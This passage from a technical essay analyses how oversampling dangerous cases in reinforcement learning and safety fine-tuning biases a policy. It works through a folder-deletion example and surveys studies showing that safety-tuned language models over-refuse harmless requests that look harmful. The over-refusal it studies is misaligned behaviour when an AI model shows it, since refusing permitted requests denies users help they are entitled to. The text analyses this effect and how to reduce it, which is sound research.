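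The folder task suggests a direct test. Researchers could train agents at danger rates of 0.5% and 20%, with labels of varying accuracy, and evaluate them all on the same folders. With the rewards used throughout, the best policies are:

| Accuracy of the label | Trained at 0.5% danger | Trained at 20% danger |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | Delete every folder | Check every folder |
| 80% to 92% | Follow the label | Check every folder |
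| Above 92% | Follow the label | Follow the label |

Here "follow the label" means deleting folders marked "backed up" and checking those marked "only copy". If the theory is right, the effect of enrichment should shrink as the labels improve and disappear once they are about 92% accurate. If agents trained on the enriched mix still checked too many "backed up" folders above that accuracy, the cause would have to be in the learner, such as incomplete training or a network that doesn't fully distinguish the two labels.

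## Limited capacity

Ambiguity can also arise inside the model. Even when an agent observes its exact state, a model with too few parameters or the wrong features may force it to assign the same action to several states, or may tie its value estimate for one state to its estimate for another.

Suppose every folder should have two backups, and the agent can see the number missing, x. A folder with x = 0 or x = 1 is safe to delete because at least one backup remains, while a folder with x = 2 is the only copy. With the usual rewards, deleting earns 2 points more than checking when x is 0 or 1, and 98 points less when x is 2. If half of the safe folders have one backup missing, the shares of x = 0, 1 and 2 are 49.75%, 49.75% and 0.5% at the natural rate, and 40%, 40% and 20% in the enriched mix. A table with a separate entry for each value of x leads to the right actions with either mix.

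### States that share an entry

Now suppose the table has only two entries, one for "nothing missing" and one for "something missing". Folders with x = 1 and x = 2 share the second entry. If s and d are their shares of the training mix, the fraction of dangerous folders behind that entry is

d / (s + d).

Deleting has the higher average reward when less than 2% of these folders are dangerous, the same threshold as for an unlabelled folder. At the natural rate the fraction is 0.005/0.5025, or about 1%, so the agent deletes them all. In the enriched mix it is 0.2/0.6, or about 33%, so the agent checks them all. The agent can see x, so it has no uncertainty about any particular folder. The sampling shares act as probabilities only because the agent must take the same action in both states.

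*Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan) analyzes Q-learning in a more flexible version of this scheme. The agent sees the true state s but stores values only for a smaller number of clusters. At each step it assigns the state to a cluster c at random, with a fixed probability P(c|s), and updates that cluster's value. To estimate a state's value, it averages the cluster values, weighted by the same probabilities.

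Under similar conditions to those for hidden states, the cluster values converge to the solution of an equation of the same form, with clusters in place of observations. The weight of each state within a cluster comes from Bayes' rule:

P(s|c) = P(c|s) d(s) / Σ P(c|s′) d(s′).

Here d(s) is the share of training steps spent in state s, and it takes the place of a base rate. The learned values therefore depend on the sampling policy, as Singh and colleagues note.

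Suppose cluster A contains every folder with x = 0, cluster B contains every folder with x = 2, and a coin toss assigns each folder with x = 1 to A or B. All the folders in A are safe. At the natural rate, 1.97% (0.005/0.25375) of the folders in B are dangerous, which is just below the threshold, so the agent deletes the only copies. In the enriched mix, half of the folders in B are dangerous, so the agent checks the only copies. It also checks the folders with one backup missing, because half of their estimated value comes from B.

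More clusters should reduce such compromises. Singh and colleagues tested this on randomly generated chains of 20 states, using an algorithm that also adjusts which states belong to which cluster. They measured how far the value estimates were from satisfying the Bellman equation in individual states. The final error fell as the number of clusters rose from 2 to 4, 10 and 20. These tests covered only value prediction, with no choice of actions.

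### A straight line through three states

Most models compute values from features of the state instead of looking them up by cluster. The simplest is a straight line, which estimates the advantage of deleting over checking as u + vx. Training chooses u and v to minimise the average squared error, so each state's error counts in proportion to its share of the mix. The true advantages of 2, 2 and −98 don't lie on a line, so no choice of u and v can match all three.

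Let s be the share of each safe state and d the share of the dangerous one. For the best line, the errors multiplied by their shares must sum to zero and have no remaining trend in x. With three evenly spaced states, this means they are in the ratio 1 : −2 : 1. Solving for the line gives an estimated advantage at x = 1 of

2 − 200 / (5 + s/d).

At the natural rate s/d is 99.5, and the estimate is about 0.09. In the enriched mix s/d is 2, and the estimate is about −27. The table compares the models, with a negative number meaning that the agent checks:

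| Model | Danger rate | None missing | One missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries | 0.5% | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two entries | 20% | 2 | −31 | −31 |
| Two soft clusters | 0.5% | 2 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Two soft clusters | 20% | 2 | −23 | −48 |
| Straight line | 0.5% | 3.0 | 0.09 | −2.8 |
| Straight line | 20% | 16 | −27 | −69 |
| Line plus squared term | any | 2 | 2 | −98 |

At the natural rate, the line leads to the right action in all three states, but by a small margin. The estimate for one missing backup turns negative at a danger rate of about 0.52%, far below the 2% threshold for states that share an entry. Lowering the estimate for the dangerous folders tilts the line, which also lowers the estimate for the folders next to them on the line. An agent deployed with the enriched fit checks nearly half of all folders unnecessarily, which lowers its average reward by about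 1 point per folder.

Too little danger in the training data causes the opposite mistake. Below a rate of about 0.2%, the line's estimate for the dangerous folders becomes positive and the agent deletes them. If the natural rate were 0.1%, oversampling danger to 0.3% would correct this without making the agent check any safe folders. So training a limited model on the natural mix doesn't necessarily give the best policy for use, and moderate oversampling can improve it.

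Adding a squared term removes the problem. The curve 2 + 50x − 50x² passes through all three values, so its weighted error is zero for every mix. No other quadratic has zero error, because three points determine a quadratic. The weights therefore stop mattering once the model can represent the right values, provided every state has a positive share.

A model may also be able to represent the right *policy* but not the right values. The rule "check if x is above 1.5" needs only a straight line. A policy-gradient method that bases the probability of deleting on u + vx could get arbitrarily close to the best policy, which would be the same for every mix. The line above fails because it is trained to match the sizes of the advantages, when only their signs matter for the action. Changing the learning method wouldn't help the two-entry table, because it can't represent the right policy either.

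### Approximation error under a different mix

Agarwal and colleagues give a general bound for models that estimate action values as a weighted sum of features. They studied a version of natural policy gradient and bounded how far its best policy falls short of a comparison policy. The bound has three parts. One shrinks as the number of updates grows, and another shrinks as the agent collects more samples. The third comes from the limits of the model:

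√( D × 4|A| ε / (1 − γ)³ ).

|A| is the number of actions, and ε bounds the average squared error of the best available fit on the training distribution. D is a density ratio like the mismatch coefficient described earlier. It is the largest factor by which a state and action are more common under the comparison policy's visits (with actions drawn evenly) than among the training starts.

A high ratio between the weights that two distributions give a state only slows learning in a table, but with limited capacity it multiplies an error that remains after any amount of training. A fit with a small average error can still be very wrong in a state that contributes little to the average. If one distribution gives every state at most D times the weight that another does, the average squared error under the first is at most D times the average under the second.

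The straight line illustrates this. At the natural rate, its average squared error is about 48, but its squared error on only copies is about 9,100. For a developer who cares only about those folders, the ratio is 200, which gives a limit of about 9,500. In the enriched mix, the average squared error rises to about 571, but the ratio falls to 5, so the limit falls to about 2,900. The actual squared error on only copies falls to about 816. Enrichment makes the line more accurate on the dangerous folders but less accurate on the others.

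If the model can represent the values of every policy it encounters, ε is zero and the term disappears, whatever the ratio. A model can do this without a separate parameter for each state. Agarwal and colleagues point to tasks in which a small set of features determines both the rewards and the transitions, so a weighted sum of those features gives the exact values. A large model with unsuitable features may do worse than a small one with the right features. The bound is an upper limit, so a large value doesn't prove that the policy is bad.

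### Why a limited model needs a weighting

When a model can't represent the best policy, it isn't obvious how to define the best policy it can represent. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, start from the usual definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. This definition can leave two policies unranked, since each may be better in different states. With a table, this doesn't matter because some policy is best in every state, but a restricted set of policies usually contains no such policy.

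The two-entry table has to use one rule for all folders with something missing, but "delete" is better if one backup remains and "check" is better if none does. To choose between them, the developer has to decide how much each state counts, which means maximising an average Σ μ(s) V(s,π) for some weighting μ.

For tasks that continue indefinitely, Naik and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward per step, which weights states by how often the policy visits them. In tasks with episodes, the total reward per episode is already an objective, and μ is the distribution of starting states. A developer who oversamples dangerous starts is therefore choosing a different μ, and for a limited model that choice helps define which policy is best.

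If the aim is the best average reward in use, importance weights can restore the natural mix of states while keeping the extra examples. The weights recover the best compromise for that mix, but only more capacity or better features can remove the need to compromise. If 1% of folders were dangerous in use, a policy based on even a perfectly reweighted line would check folders that still have a backup.

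### When the update itself has the wrong weights

In the cases so far, the agent finds the best policy its model allows for the training mix. When parameters are shared, a mismatch in the weights can also move training away from a good policy, towards one that isn't best for any reasonable mix.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings* (Graves, Imani and colleagues, 2021) analyses state weighting for agents that learn from data collected by another policy. The update is a weighted sum of one gradient per state, Σ d(s) g(s), where d(s) is the weight and g(s) the gradient. If the model can make every g(s) zero at once, the sum is zero whatever the weights, so the resulting policy is a stationary point of training for any weighting. Otherwise, the sum is zero only if the weighted gradients cancel one another, which depends on the weights.

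Their counterexample has three states. From the start, action A leads to state 1 and action B leads to state 2. A is better in state 1 and B is better in state 2, but the two states have the same features in the model, so the policy must act the same way in both. Always choosing A gives the best result. The policy that collects the data chooses A only a quarter of the time, so state 2 makes up 37.5% of the data and state 1 makes up 12.5%.

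Graves and colleagues started the learning policy close to the optimum, with a 90% chance of choosing A. They applied a widely used update that weights each state by its share of the data. State 2 counted three times as much as state 1, so the update raised the probability of B in both. This made reaching state 1 less valuable, and the policy gradually switched to B at the start too. It ended up choosing B everywhere, even though the updates used exact action values.

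The correct gradient also accounts for how often the learning policy would reach each state from earlier ones. With A at 90%, this gives state 1 a weight of 0.575 and state 2 a weight of 0.425, so A becomes more likely. Near the initial policy, the faulty update is equivalent to maximising an objective in which state 1 has a weight of −0.325, so lowering the value in state 1 raises the objective.

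Applying half of the correction was enough to reach the optimum in this example. In a longer version with 11 states, though, estimating the correct weights from data added a lot of noise, and the agent did much worse than one given the exact weights.

Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, found an even worse outcome with the shortcut that Wang and colleagues showed to be safe for tables, which is to weight early and late states equally despite discounting. In their example, a single parameter sets the probability of action A in every state. The rewards are:

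| Step | Always A | Always B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | +1 | −1 |
| Second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Later outcome | +100 | −100 |

The discount factor is zero, so the agent considers only immediate rewards. Always choosing A is best for this agent, since only the first reward counts, and also for one that values all rewards equally. But the shortcut gives the second choice the same weight as the first. The second choice pushes the policy towards B twice as strongly as the first pushes it towards A, so every update makes B more likely. The policy approaches "always B", the worst possible policy by both measures, with totals of −1 and −99.

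The updates would favour A if the second state's weight were less than half of the first's. Neither counterexample involves deliberate oversampling, so applying them to it is an inference. The inference is most direct when a developer replays stored states from the middle of episodes more often and leaves the rest of the update unchanged. Starting new episodes in those states and following the full gradient would at least maximise the average reward over the new mix of starting states.

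Nota and Thomas found that all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library omit the explicit discount weighting. Such methods still work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider the reason an open question. Graves and colleagues suggest that large neural networks may often have enough capacity to make the weights unimportant.

### A larger safety model

Language models have far more capacity than a straight line, but safety training also requires much finer distinctions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the training of an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company trained one "teacher" model for technical skills and another for safety and helpfulness, then used both to train the final model. The safety part of the second teacher's reinforcement learning contained five harmful requests for every harmless one. A response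 to a harmless request passed if it answered the request, and a response to a harmful one passed if it refused or offered a safer kind of help.

Suppose a pass earns 1 point and a failure 0, and a model can't tell some harmless requests from harmful ones. It should refuse all of these requests if more than half are harmful. In a mix of five harmful requests to one harmless, 83% are harmful, so refusing scores higher. In ordinary use, where harmful requests may be a small minority even among the ones the model confuses, answering would score higher. Safety tasks made up only 5% of the teacher's training mix, but most of the other 95% would not offset this effect, because the best choice depends on the ratio among the requests the model confuses, and a request to fix a spreadsheet is unlikely to be one of them.

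During reinforcement learning, the safety teacher's pass rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its pass rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Reflection AI saw the same pattern throughout its training iterations. When it trained the final model from the two teachers, the changes partly reversed. A mix dominated by harmful requests could produce this shift towards refusal, but the company does not report comparing it with a different mix.

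The paper does compare model sizes. In early iterations, the safety teacher was enlarged from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same training data and recipe. Over-refusal on a preliminary version of the safety test fell by a relative 48.7%. The pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%, though it is unclear whether that is relative or in percentage points. The five-to-one ratio describes the released model's training and may not apply to these earlier runs.

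Reflection AI concludes that greater capacity can substantially improve responses to permissible requests. A plausible explanation from the theory is that a small model that cannot tell some harmless requests from harmful ones will refuse them all when harmful requests are oversampled in training. A larger model can separate some of these requests and answer the harmless ones. If it separates them imperfectly, it will also answer a few harmful requests that the smaller model refused.

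The larger teacher might instead have become more willing to answer without distinguishing requests any better. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations if we know the error rates, but the company doesn't give them for this comparison. As a rough guide, suppose the larger teacher performed like the released model, which failed to help with 18.5% of harmless requests and declined 88.9% of harmful ones. The smaller teacher's rates would then have been about 36% and 92%. In the standard model, sensitivity (d′) would have risen from about 1.8 to 2.1, so the larger teacher would have been both better at telling requests apart and more willing to answer. If both teachers had much lower error rates, the same changes could leave sensitivity unchanged.

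Even a real improvement in sensitivity wouldn't show that greater capacity caused it. Larger models usually pick up more knowledge in pretraining, which may help them recognise an innocent use of an alarming word. They also tend to learn more from the same number of examples, so the smaller teacher may have had the capacity to draw the distinctions but needed more training to learn them. The two teachers may also have refused at different rates before safety training. To isolate capacity, researchers would have to train both sizes on several mixes of harmful and harmless requests until performance levelled off. If the smaller model lacks capacity, its refusals should depend more on the share of harmful requests than the larger model's do.

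The released model's mistakes were most common near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. It answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of sensitive requests labeled permissible in the test. It refused 2.3% of 100,000 prompts from real conversations and redirected another 1.1%. Limited capacity would produce this pattern, since similar requests are the hardest to separate. Missing information about the user's intent would also produce it, and a larger model couldn't supply that information.

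## Shared representations in large networks

A large network usually has enough capacity to check folders marked "only copy" and delete those marked "backed up". But until it learns to tell them apart, training on one kind of folder also changes what it does with the other. Oversampling dangerous states can therefore make an agent too cautious for a while, even if the danger is visible and the network could represent the right policy. How long this lasts depends on how much the network's representations of the two kinds of folder overlap and on what else is in the training data.

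### How an update on one input reaches another

Let f(x) be the network's output on input x. Here it is an estimate of how much more the agent earns by checking a folder than by deleting it, so the agent checks when f(x) is positive. Training on another input x′ adjusts the parameters to bring f(x′) closer to its target. If the learning rate η is small, the output on x then changes by about

η × e(x′) × k(x,x′).

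The error e(x′) is the target for x′ minus the current output. The gradient similarity k(x,x′) measures how much the outputs for x and x′ depend on the same parameters. To calculate it, we multiply the two outputs' derivatives with respect to each parameter and add up the products. For two different states, k is always zero in a table but rarely zero in a network, so updating the network's output for x′ usually changes its output for x too. Oversampling x′ repeats this change.

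The true values in the folder task are 98 for "only copy" and −2 for "backed up". Suppose both estimates start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and k is 1 within each kind of folder and 0.8 between the two kinds. One update on an "only copy" folder raises its own estimate to 9.8 and the "backed up" estimate to 7.84. The agent would now check backed-up folders, although it has never trained on one. Each update on a backed-up folder then closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and −2. After sixteen updates the estimate is about −0.2, and the agent deletes backed-up folders again. The same updates lower the "only copy" estimate to about 3.4, which is still positive, so the agent acts correctly on both kinds of folder.

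In real training the two kinds of folder arrive together. If each update averages over the whole mix, the same formula gives:

| Similarity | Share of only copies | Mistake early in training | Updates until both actions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5% | Deletes only copies | About 70 |
| 0.8 | 20% | Checks backed-up folders | About 360 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | Deletes only copies | About 1,500 |
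| 0.99 | 20% | Checks backed-up folders | About 7,200 |

The estimates approach 98 and −2 in all four cases. The mix affects which mistake the agent makes during training and how long it takes to correct it. If the similarity were exactly 1, the network could not separate the folders, and the mistake would be permanent, as it is for a model with too little capacity.

The calculation assumes that the similarity stays the same throughout training, which seems a reasonable approximation for fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compared the full set of similarities in a language model before and during fine-tuning and found almost the same pattern, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean an identical pattern).

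### Harmless requests that look harmful

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" contains an alarming word, but a programmer can see at once that it is harmless. If a safety-tuned model refuses to answer it, the reason is unlikely to be missing information. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes such refusals to gradient similarity.

Three language models were trained to imitate helpful answers to 20,000 ordinary requests and refusals of 1,000 toxic requests. This method is called supervised fine-tuning. The two larger models then responded safely to over 90% of harmful test requests, and the smallest to over 75%. But all three refused more than 20% of the requests that only looked toxic.

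While tuning the smallest model, Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases for one toxic request, one that only looked toxic (about eliminating jobs at a company) and one ordinary request (about how hurricanes form). The refusal probability for the ordinary request reached about 10% in the early and middle phases, although the training data contained twenty times as many ordinary requests as toxic ones.

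They also estimated the average similarity between 25 requests of each kind. It was high between toxic requests and harmless ones that look toxic, and stayed fairly stable throughout tuning. By the formula above, every refusal the model learns for a toxic request should therefore raise the probability of refusing its harmless look-alikes. The measure gives the size of the similarity but not its sign, so the evidence that the effect is towards refusal comes from the rising refusal probabilities.

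To test the explanation, Lu and colleagues added a stage before safety tuning that trained the model's middle layers to represent toxic and toxic-looking requests differently. This substantially reduced the similarity between the representations. In a second comparison, they used the toxic-looking requests as ordinary training examples with helpful answers. The table shows how often each model answered harmless requests from OR-Bench, a test set of toxic-looking requests that none of the training stages used. The share of safe responses to harmful requests is in brackets.

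| Model | Standard tuning | With toxic-looking examples added | With the separating stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

The safety data were the same in all three columns, so the separating stage made the models answer far more harmless requests without giving them fewer toxic examples. It also lowered Llama's score on one test of general knowledge from 45% to 39%. The experiment supports the view that spillover depends on similarity. It provides less evidence about frequency, because the share of toxic requests was always the same.

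### Safe examples help most when they resemble the danger

In the folder calculation, sixteen safe examples offset the effect of one dangerous example because they were examples of the same backed-up folder that the agent had started to check. Training on unrelated harmless tasks would have had much less effect. If their similarity to the backed-up folder is close to zero, even a very large number of them may leave the estimate for that folder unchanged.

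Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this idea on language models. A request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video". A model that learns to refuse the whole request may start refusing these parts too. Xue and colleagues call these parts *refusal triggers* and extracted them by having GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request without the harmful intent.

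After supervised tuning on a mix of harmful and harmless data, an uncensored version of Llama-3-8B refused 71% of the rewritten requests, up from 4%. When GPT-4o rephrased them to be less and less like the originals, the refusal rate fell to 64% and then to 45%. Refusal therefore spread well beyond the harmful requests, but less to requests that differed more from them.

They then compared two sets of harmless training data. One was a general collection of about 22,000 instructions, and the other consisted of 248 examples built from the triggers. The table gives the share of harmless test requests that the Llama model refused:

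| Harmless test set | Before tuning | Supervised, general data | Supervised, trigger data | RL, general data | RL, trigger data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Harmless requests in JailbreakBench | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| Hard requests in OR-Bench | 17% | 99.9% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
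| Database queries (SQL) | 1% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The 248 trigger examples reduced over-refusal far more than the 22,000 general ones, but the two sets differ in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show why. When Xue and colleagues rephrased the trigger examples to be less similar to the harmful requests, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%. This suggests that the trigger data worked because it was similar to the harmful requests.

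The trigger data also made the models less safe. The share of harmful requests in SorryBench that the models answered rose from 1% to 8% after supervised tuning and from 8% to 25% after reinforcement learning. The theory predicts this side effect because the similarity k(x,x′) is the same in both directions. If learning to refuse a harmful request makes the model more likely to refuse a similar harmless one, then learning to answer the harmless request makes it more likely to answer the harmful one. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a version of this symmetry for a single update.

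The last two columns are the most relevant to reinforcement learning. With general data, supervised tuning led the model to refuse nearly all mathematics and database tasks, while reinforcement learning barely changed its behaviour on them. But after reinforcement learning, the model still refused 67% and 98% of the requests that resembled harmful ones. Reinforcement learning seems to confine the unwanted refusals to requests similar to harmful ones.

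### How far updates spread in reinforcement learning

Other comparisons also show that reinforcement learning disturbs a model less than supervised tuning does. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding. With supervised tuning, the parameter changes for different tasks had cosine similarities of about 0.1 or more in magnitude, and training on one task lowered accuracy on the others by an average of 5.1 points. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, the changes were over a hundred times smaller, their similarities averaged about 0.00001, and accuracy on the other tasks rose by 2.3 points.

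Zhu and colleagues give two reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, which need only small adjustments. The advantages within a GRPO group also add up to zero, which cancels the part of the gradient that all the responses share. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) isolates the effect of using the model's own responses in mathematics training. The size of the parameter change was 6.5 with ordinary supervised tuning, 2.36 with supervised tuning on the model's own accepted responses, and 0.78 with reinforcement learning.

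In reinforcement learning, training on one kind of input can noticeably change performance on another. In Zhu and colleagues' results, training on mathematics raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%, even though the parameter changes for the two tasks were nearly perpendicular. Evidently, parameter changes can have a near-zero cosine across millions of parameters and still share a large effect on behaviour.

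When tasks are all of one kind, a model can improve on each mainly through transfer from the others. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Don't Let Gains FADE* after training a 35-billion-parameter model to fix software. Its success rate rose from 44% to 74% on its training tasks and from 44% to 77% on a separate set it had never trained on. The model also did as well on training tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had practised.

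Transfer can also do harm. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found that the gradients for chat and mathematics often conflicted when a model was trained on both with reinforcement learning. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a conflict between individual prompts. Some methods give harder prompts more weight to raise the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. If those prompts interfere with the others, single attempts can succeed less often.

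In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) derived the counterpart of the spillover formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty towards a reference model. To first order, each sampled response changes the output on every other input in proportion to its penalized reward and the gradient similarity. One component of that similarity comes from the features in the network's last layer, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, even between unrelated examples.

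Two folders that differ in one line of text are surely more alike than mathematics and chat are. We should therefore expect an update on "only copy" folders to affect "backed up" folders in reinforcement learning too, but none of these studies measured that kind of pair.

### Why the effect of weights can fade

Spillover is temporary if the network eventually learns to separate the two inputs. Even then, the training mix might affect how it treats new inputs that fall between them. Research on classifiers has found that this effect can also fade.

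Suppose a network gives each folder a danger score, and all safe training folders score 0 while all dangerous ones score 1. A final layer learns a cut-off c and a slope s, which determines how sharply the prediction changes around the cut-off. It trains with *logistic loss*, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. Once the model classifies an example correctly and with confidence, its loss is roughly exp(−m), where the margin m is the slope times the distance from the cut-off. If w_S and w_D are the shares of safe and dangerous folders, the total is about

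w_S exp(−sc) + w_D exp(−s(1 − c)).

For a given slope, the best cut-off is

c = ½ + log(w_S/w_D) / (2s).

The shares still appear in this formula, but divided by the slope:

| Slope | Cut-off at 0.5% danger | Cut-off at 20% danger |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.503 | 0.501 |

With a slope of 10, a new folder that scores 0.65 counts as safe in one column and dangerous in the other, but with a slope of 100 it counts as dangerous in both. The slope keeps growing because a steeper slope always lowers the loss once every training example is on the correct side. As it grows, the cut-off approaches the point halfway between the two groups. This is the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one furthest from the nearest examples on either side. It depends on where the examples lie, not on how many are in each group.

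The argument requires *separable* data, meaning the model can classify every training example correctly. Many large networks can do this even on messy data.

### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Soudry and colleagues proved that linear models approach the maximum-margin boundary. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, asked whether example weights also stop mattering in realistic networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other.

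Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test pictures the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data there was no clear relationship. Networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on a test picture's label 82% of the time on average, while networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The starting point therefore mattered at least as much as the weighting.

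The effect of the weights faded slowly. In Byrd and Lipton's test on paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions of the language model BERT took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers typically fine-tune it for three or four. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), reported the same results for both methods, except that L2 regularisation helped only when the two classes were equally common in the training data.

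When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the pictures of one class, the network labelled more test pictures as the other class. The effect lasted, and weighting the remaining pictures more heavily did not undo it. Repeating a picture leaves the set of training points unchanged, while removing or adding distinct pictures can move the boundary between classes. A developer who oversamples danger by replaying the same fifty dangerous folders in effect only gives them more weight. A simulator that generates thousands of new dangerous folders also changes where the training examples lie, so its influence on nearby cases may last.

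### Theory and a reply

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for linear models on separable data, the decision boundary approaches the maximum-margin one for any bounded weights. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of updates, and the weights affect only the constant factor. Halving the bound reached after 1,000 updates takes a million updates in total, so the weights can matter throughout any realistic training run.

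They proved that the weights permanently affect the solution when a linear model can't separate the data. They also showed that the margin of a non-linear network that does separate the data again approaches its maximum with any weights, provided the penalty on large parameters shrinks to zero. Strong regularisation and early stopping keep the parameters from growing without limit, which preserves the influence of the weights.

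Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the cause is the loss function and not the size of the network. Under logistic loss, the contribution of a well-classified example falls exponentially, which eventually overwhelms any fixed weight. They replaced this with a loss that falls like a power of the margin, such as 1/m. In the danger-score example, the best cut-off then satisfies

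c/(1 − c) = √(w_S/w_D).

This gives 0.93 at the natural rate and 0.67 at the enriched one, whatever the slope, so the difference persists. In their experiments on two image datasets, networks were trained to classify every training image correctly. The weights affected these networks under this loss but had almost no effect under the usual one. The new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9%.

These results concern labels that a network can learn perfectly. Fading is not always desirable, because if a folder that scores 0.65 is truly ambiguous, the right action depends on the base rate and the possible loss, and the maximum-margin boundary does not depend on either.

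### Whether the effect fades in reinforcement learning

The three papers on fading all studied supervised classifiers. A short calculation suggests why their results might carry over. Consider a softmax policy with two actions in a visible state, and let z be the score of the better action minus the score of the other. The policy picks the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(z)), which is about exp(−z) when z is large. If the state makes up a share w of the episodes and the better action earns G more, the total reward falls short of the maximum by about

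Σ w G exp(−z),

with the sum running over the states. This has the same form as the weighted loss above, with wG as the weight. For a network that can act correctly in every state, both the frequency of danger and the size of the loss should therefore lose their influence on the boundary if training with exact gradients goes on long enough. This is an inference from the formula, and several features of real training could prevent it.

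Language-model fine-tuning is usually far too short for the effect of example weights to fade. Lu and colleagues' safety tuning took three or four passes through the data, about as many as developers use for BERT. Reweighting does make a difference over such short periods. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that reweighting the training examples reduced the loss of general skills in a two-billion-parameter model.

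In reinforcement learning, Decugis and colleagues found that the weights on prompts determine which prompts improve fastest. A standard variant of GRPO favoured tasks that the model already solved about half the time, and the hardest tasks improved more slowly. Methods that gave hard tasks more weight spread the gains more evenly. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concludes from an idealised model of training that extra weight on hard prompts helps most when the initial success rate is low.

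One result looks like fading. In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) reused prompts that a model solved about half the time. Accuracy on mathematics at first rose faster than with ordinary training, but then levelled off and converged with it. Baroian and Berger blame overly aggressive settings, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the weights would have faded anyway.

Unlike L2 regularisation, a penalty towards a reference model does not preserve the effect of frequency. L2 regularisation limits the size of parameters that all states share. In the danger-score example, it might hold the slope at 10, which would keep the cut-offs at 0.76 and 0.57. The reference penalty applies to the action probabilities in each state separately, so the best policy is the same at any danger rate, as we saw for tabular learners.

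If a network can match this policy in every state, the penalty alone does not give how often a state is sampled a lasting effect. The penalty might even make that effect on the training states disappear sooner, because the target is a fixed set of probabilities rather than a score that grows forever.

Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of their training pictures, and the effect of the importance weights still faded, because the network memorised the wrong labels. An agent that keeps sampling new outcomes can't memorise the noise in its rewards this way. But if the errors average out within each state, the best action there stays the same, and how often the agent samples the state has no lasting effect on it.

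Systematic errors are more troublesome because a shared network can spread them to other states, especially if the states where they occur are common. *RESTRAIN* (2025) trained a model on rewards derived from the model's own answers, which are often wrong. The model kept improving when the prompts had weights fixed in advance. Without weights, it learned slightly faster at first, but its accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,500 steps. The weights mattered more as training went on, the opposite of what Byrd and Lipton found.

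A reinforcement-learning agent's data depend on its policy, because it learns about an action only by trying it. A classifier, by contrast, receives the same examples whatever it predicts. Suppose spillover from "only copy" folders has raised the probability of checking a backed-up folder to 99.9%. A GRPO group of 32 attempts then contains no deletion about 97% of the time. When that happens, all 32 attempts earn 8 points, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

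Even exact gradients would correct the mistake slowly. In the two-action case, the size of the update is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. At p = 0.1%, this is 250 times smaller than at 50%. Supervised training avoids this problem because it makes the largest updates on the examples that the model gets most wrong. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the policy gradient as self-reinforcing because, as an easy case improves, its gradient grows and takes a larger share of the next update, leaving less for the hard cases.

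An early push towards caution could therefore last much longer than the 360 updates in the folder calculation, which assumed that the agent learns from every folder whichever action it takes. The effect is still temporary in principle, as long as the agent keeps trying both actions, but training may end before it fades. Mixing in backed-up folders from the start, or making the agent delete some of them at random, would give it the experience it needs to correct the mistake.

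## What language-model safety training shows

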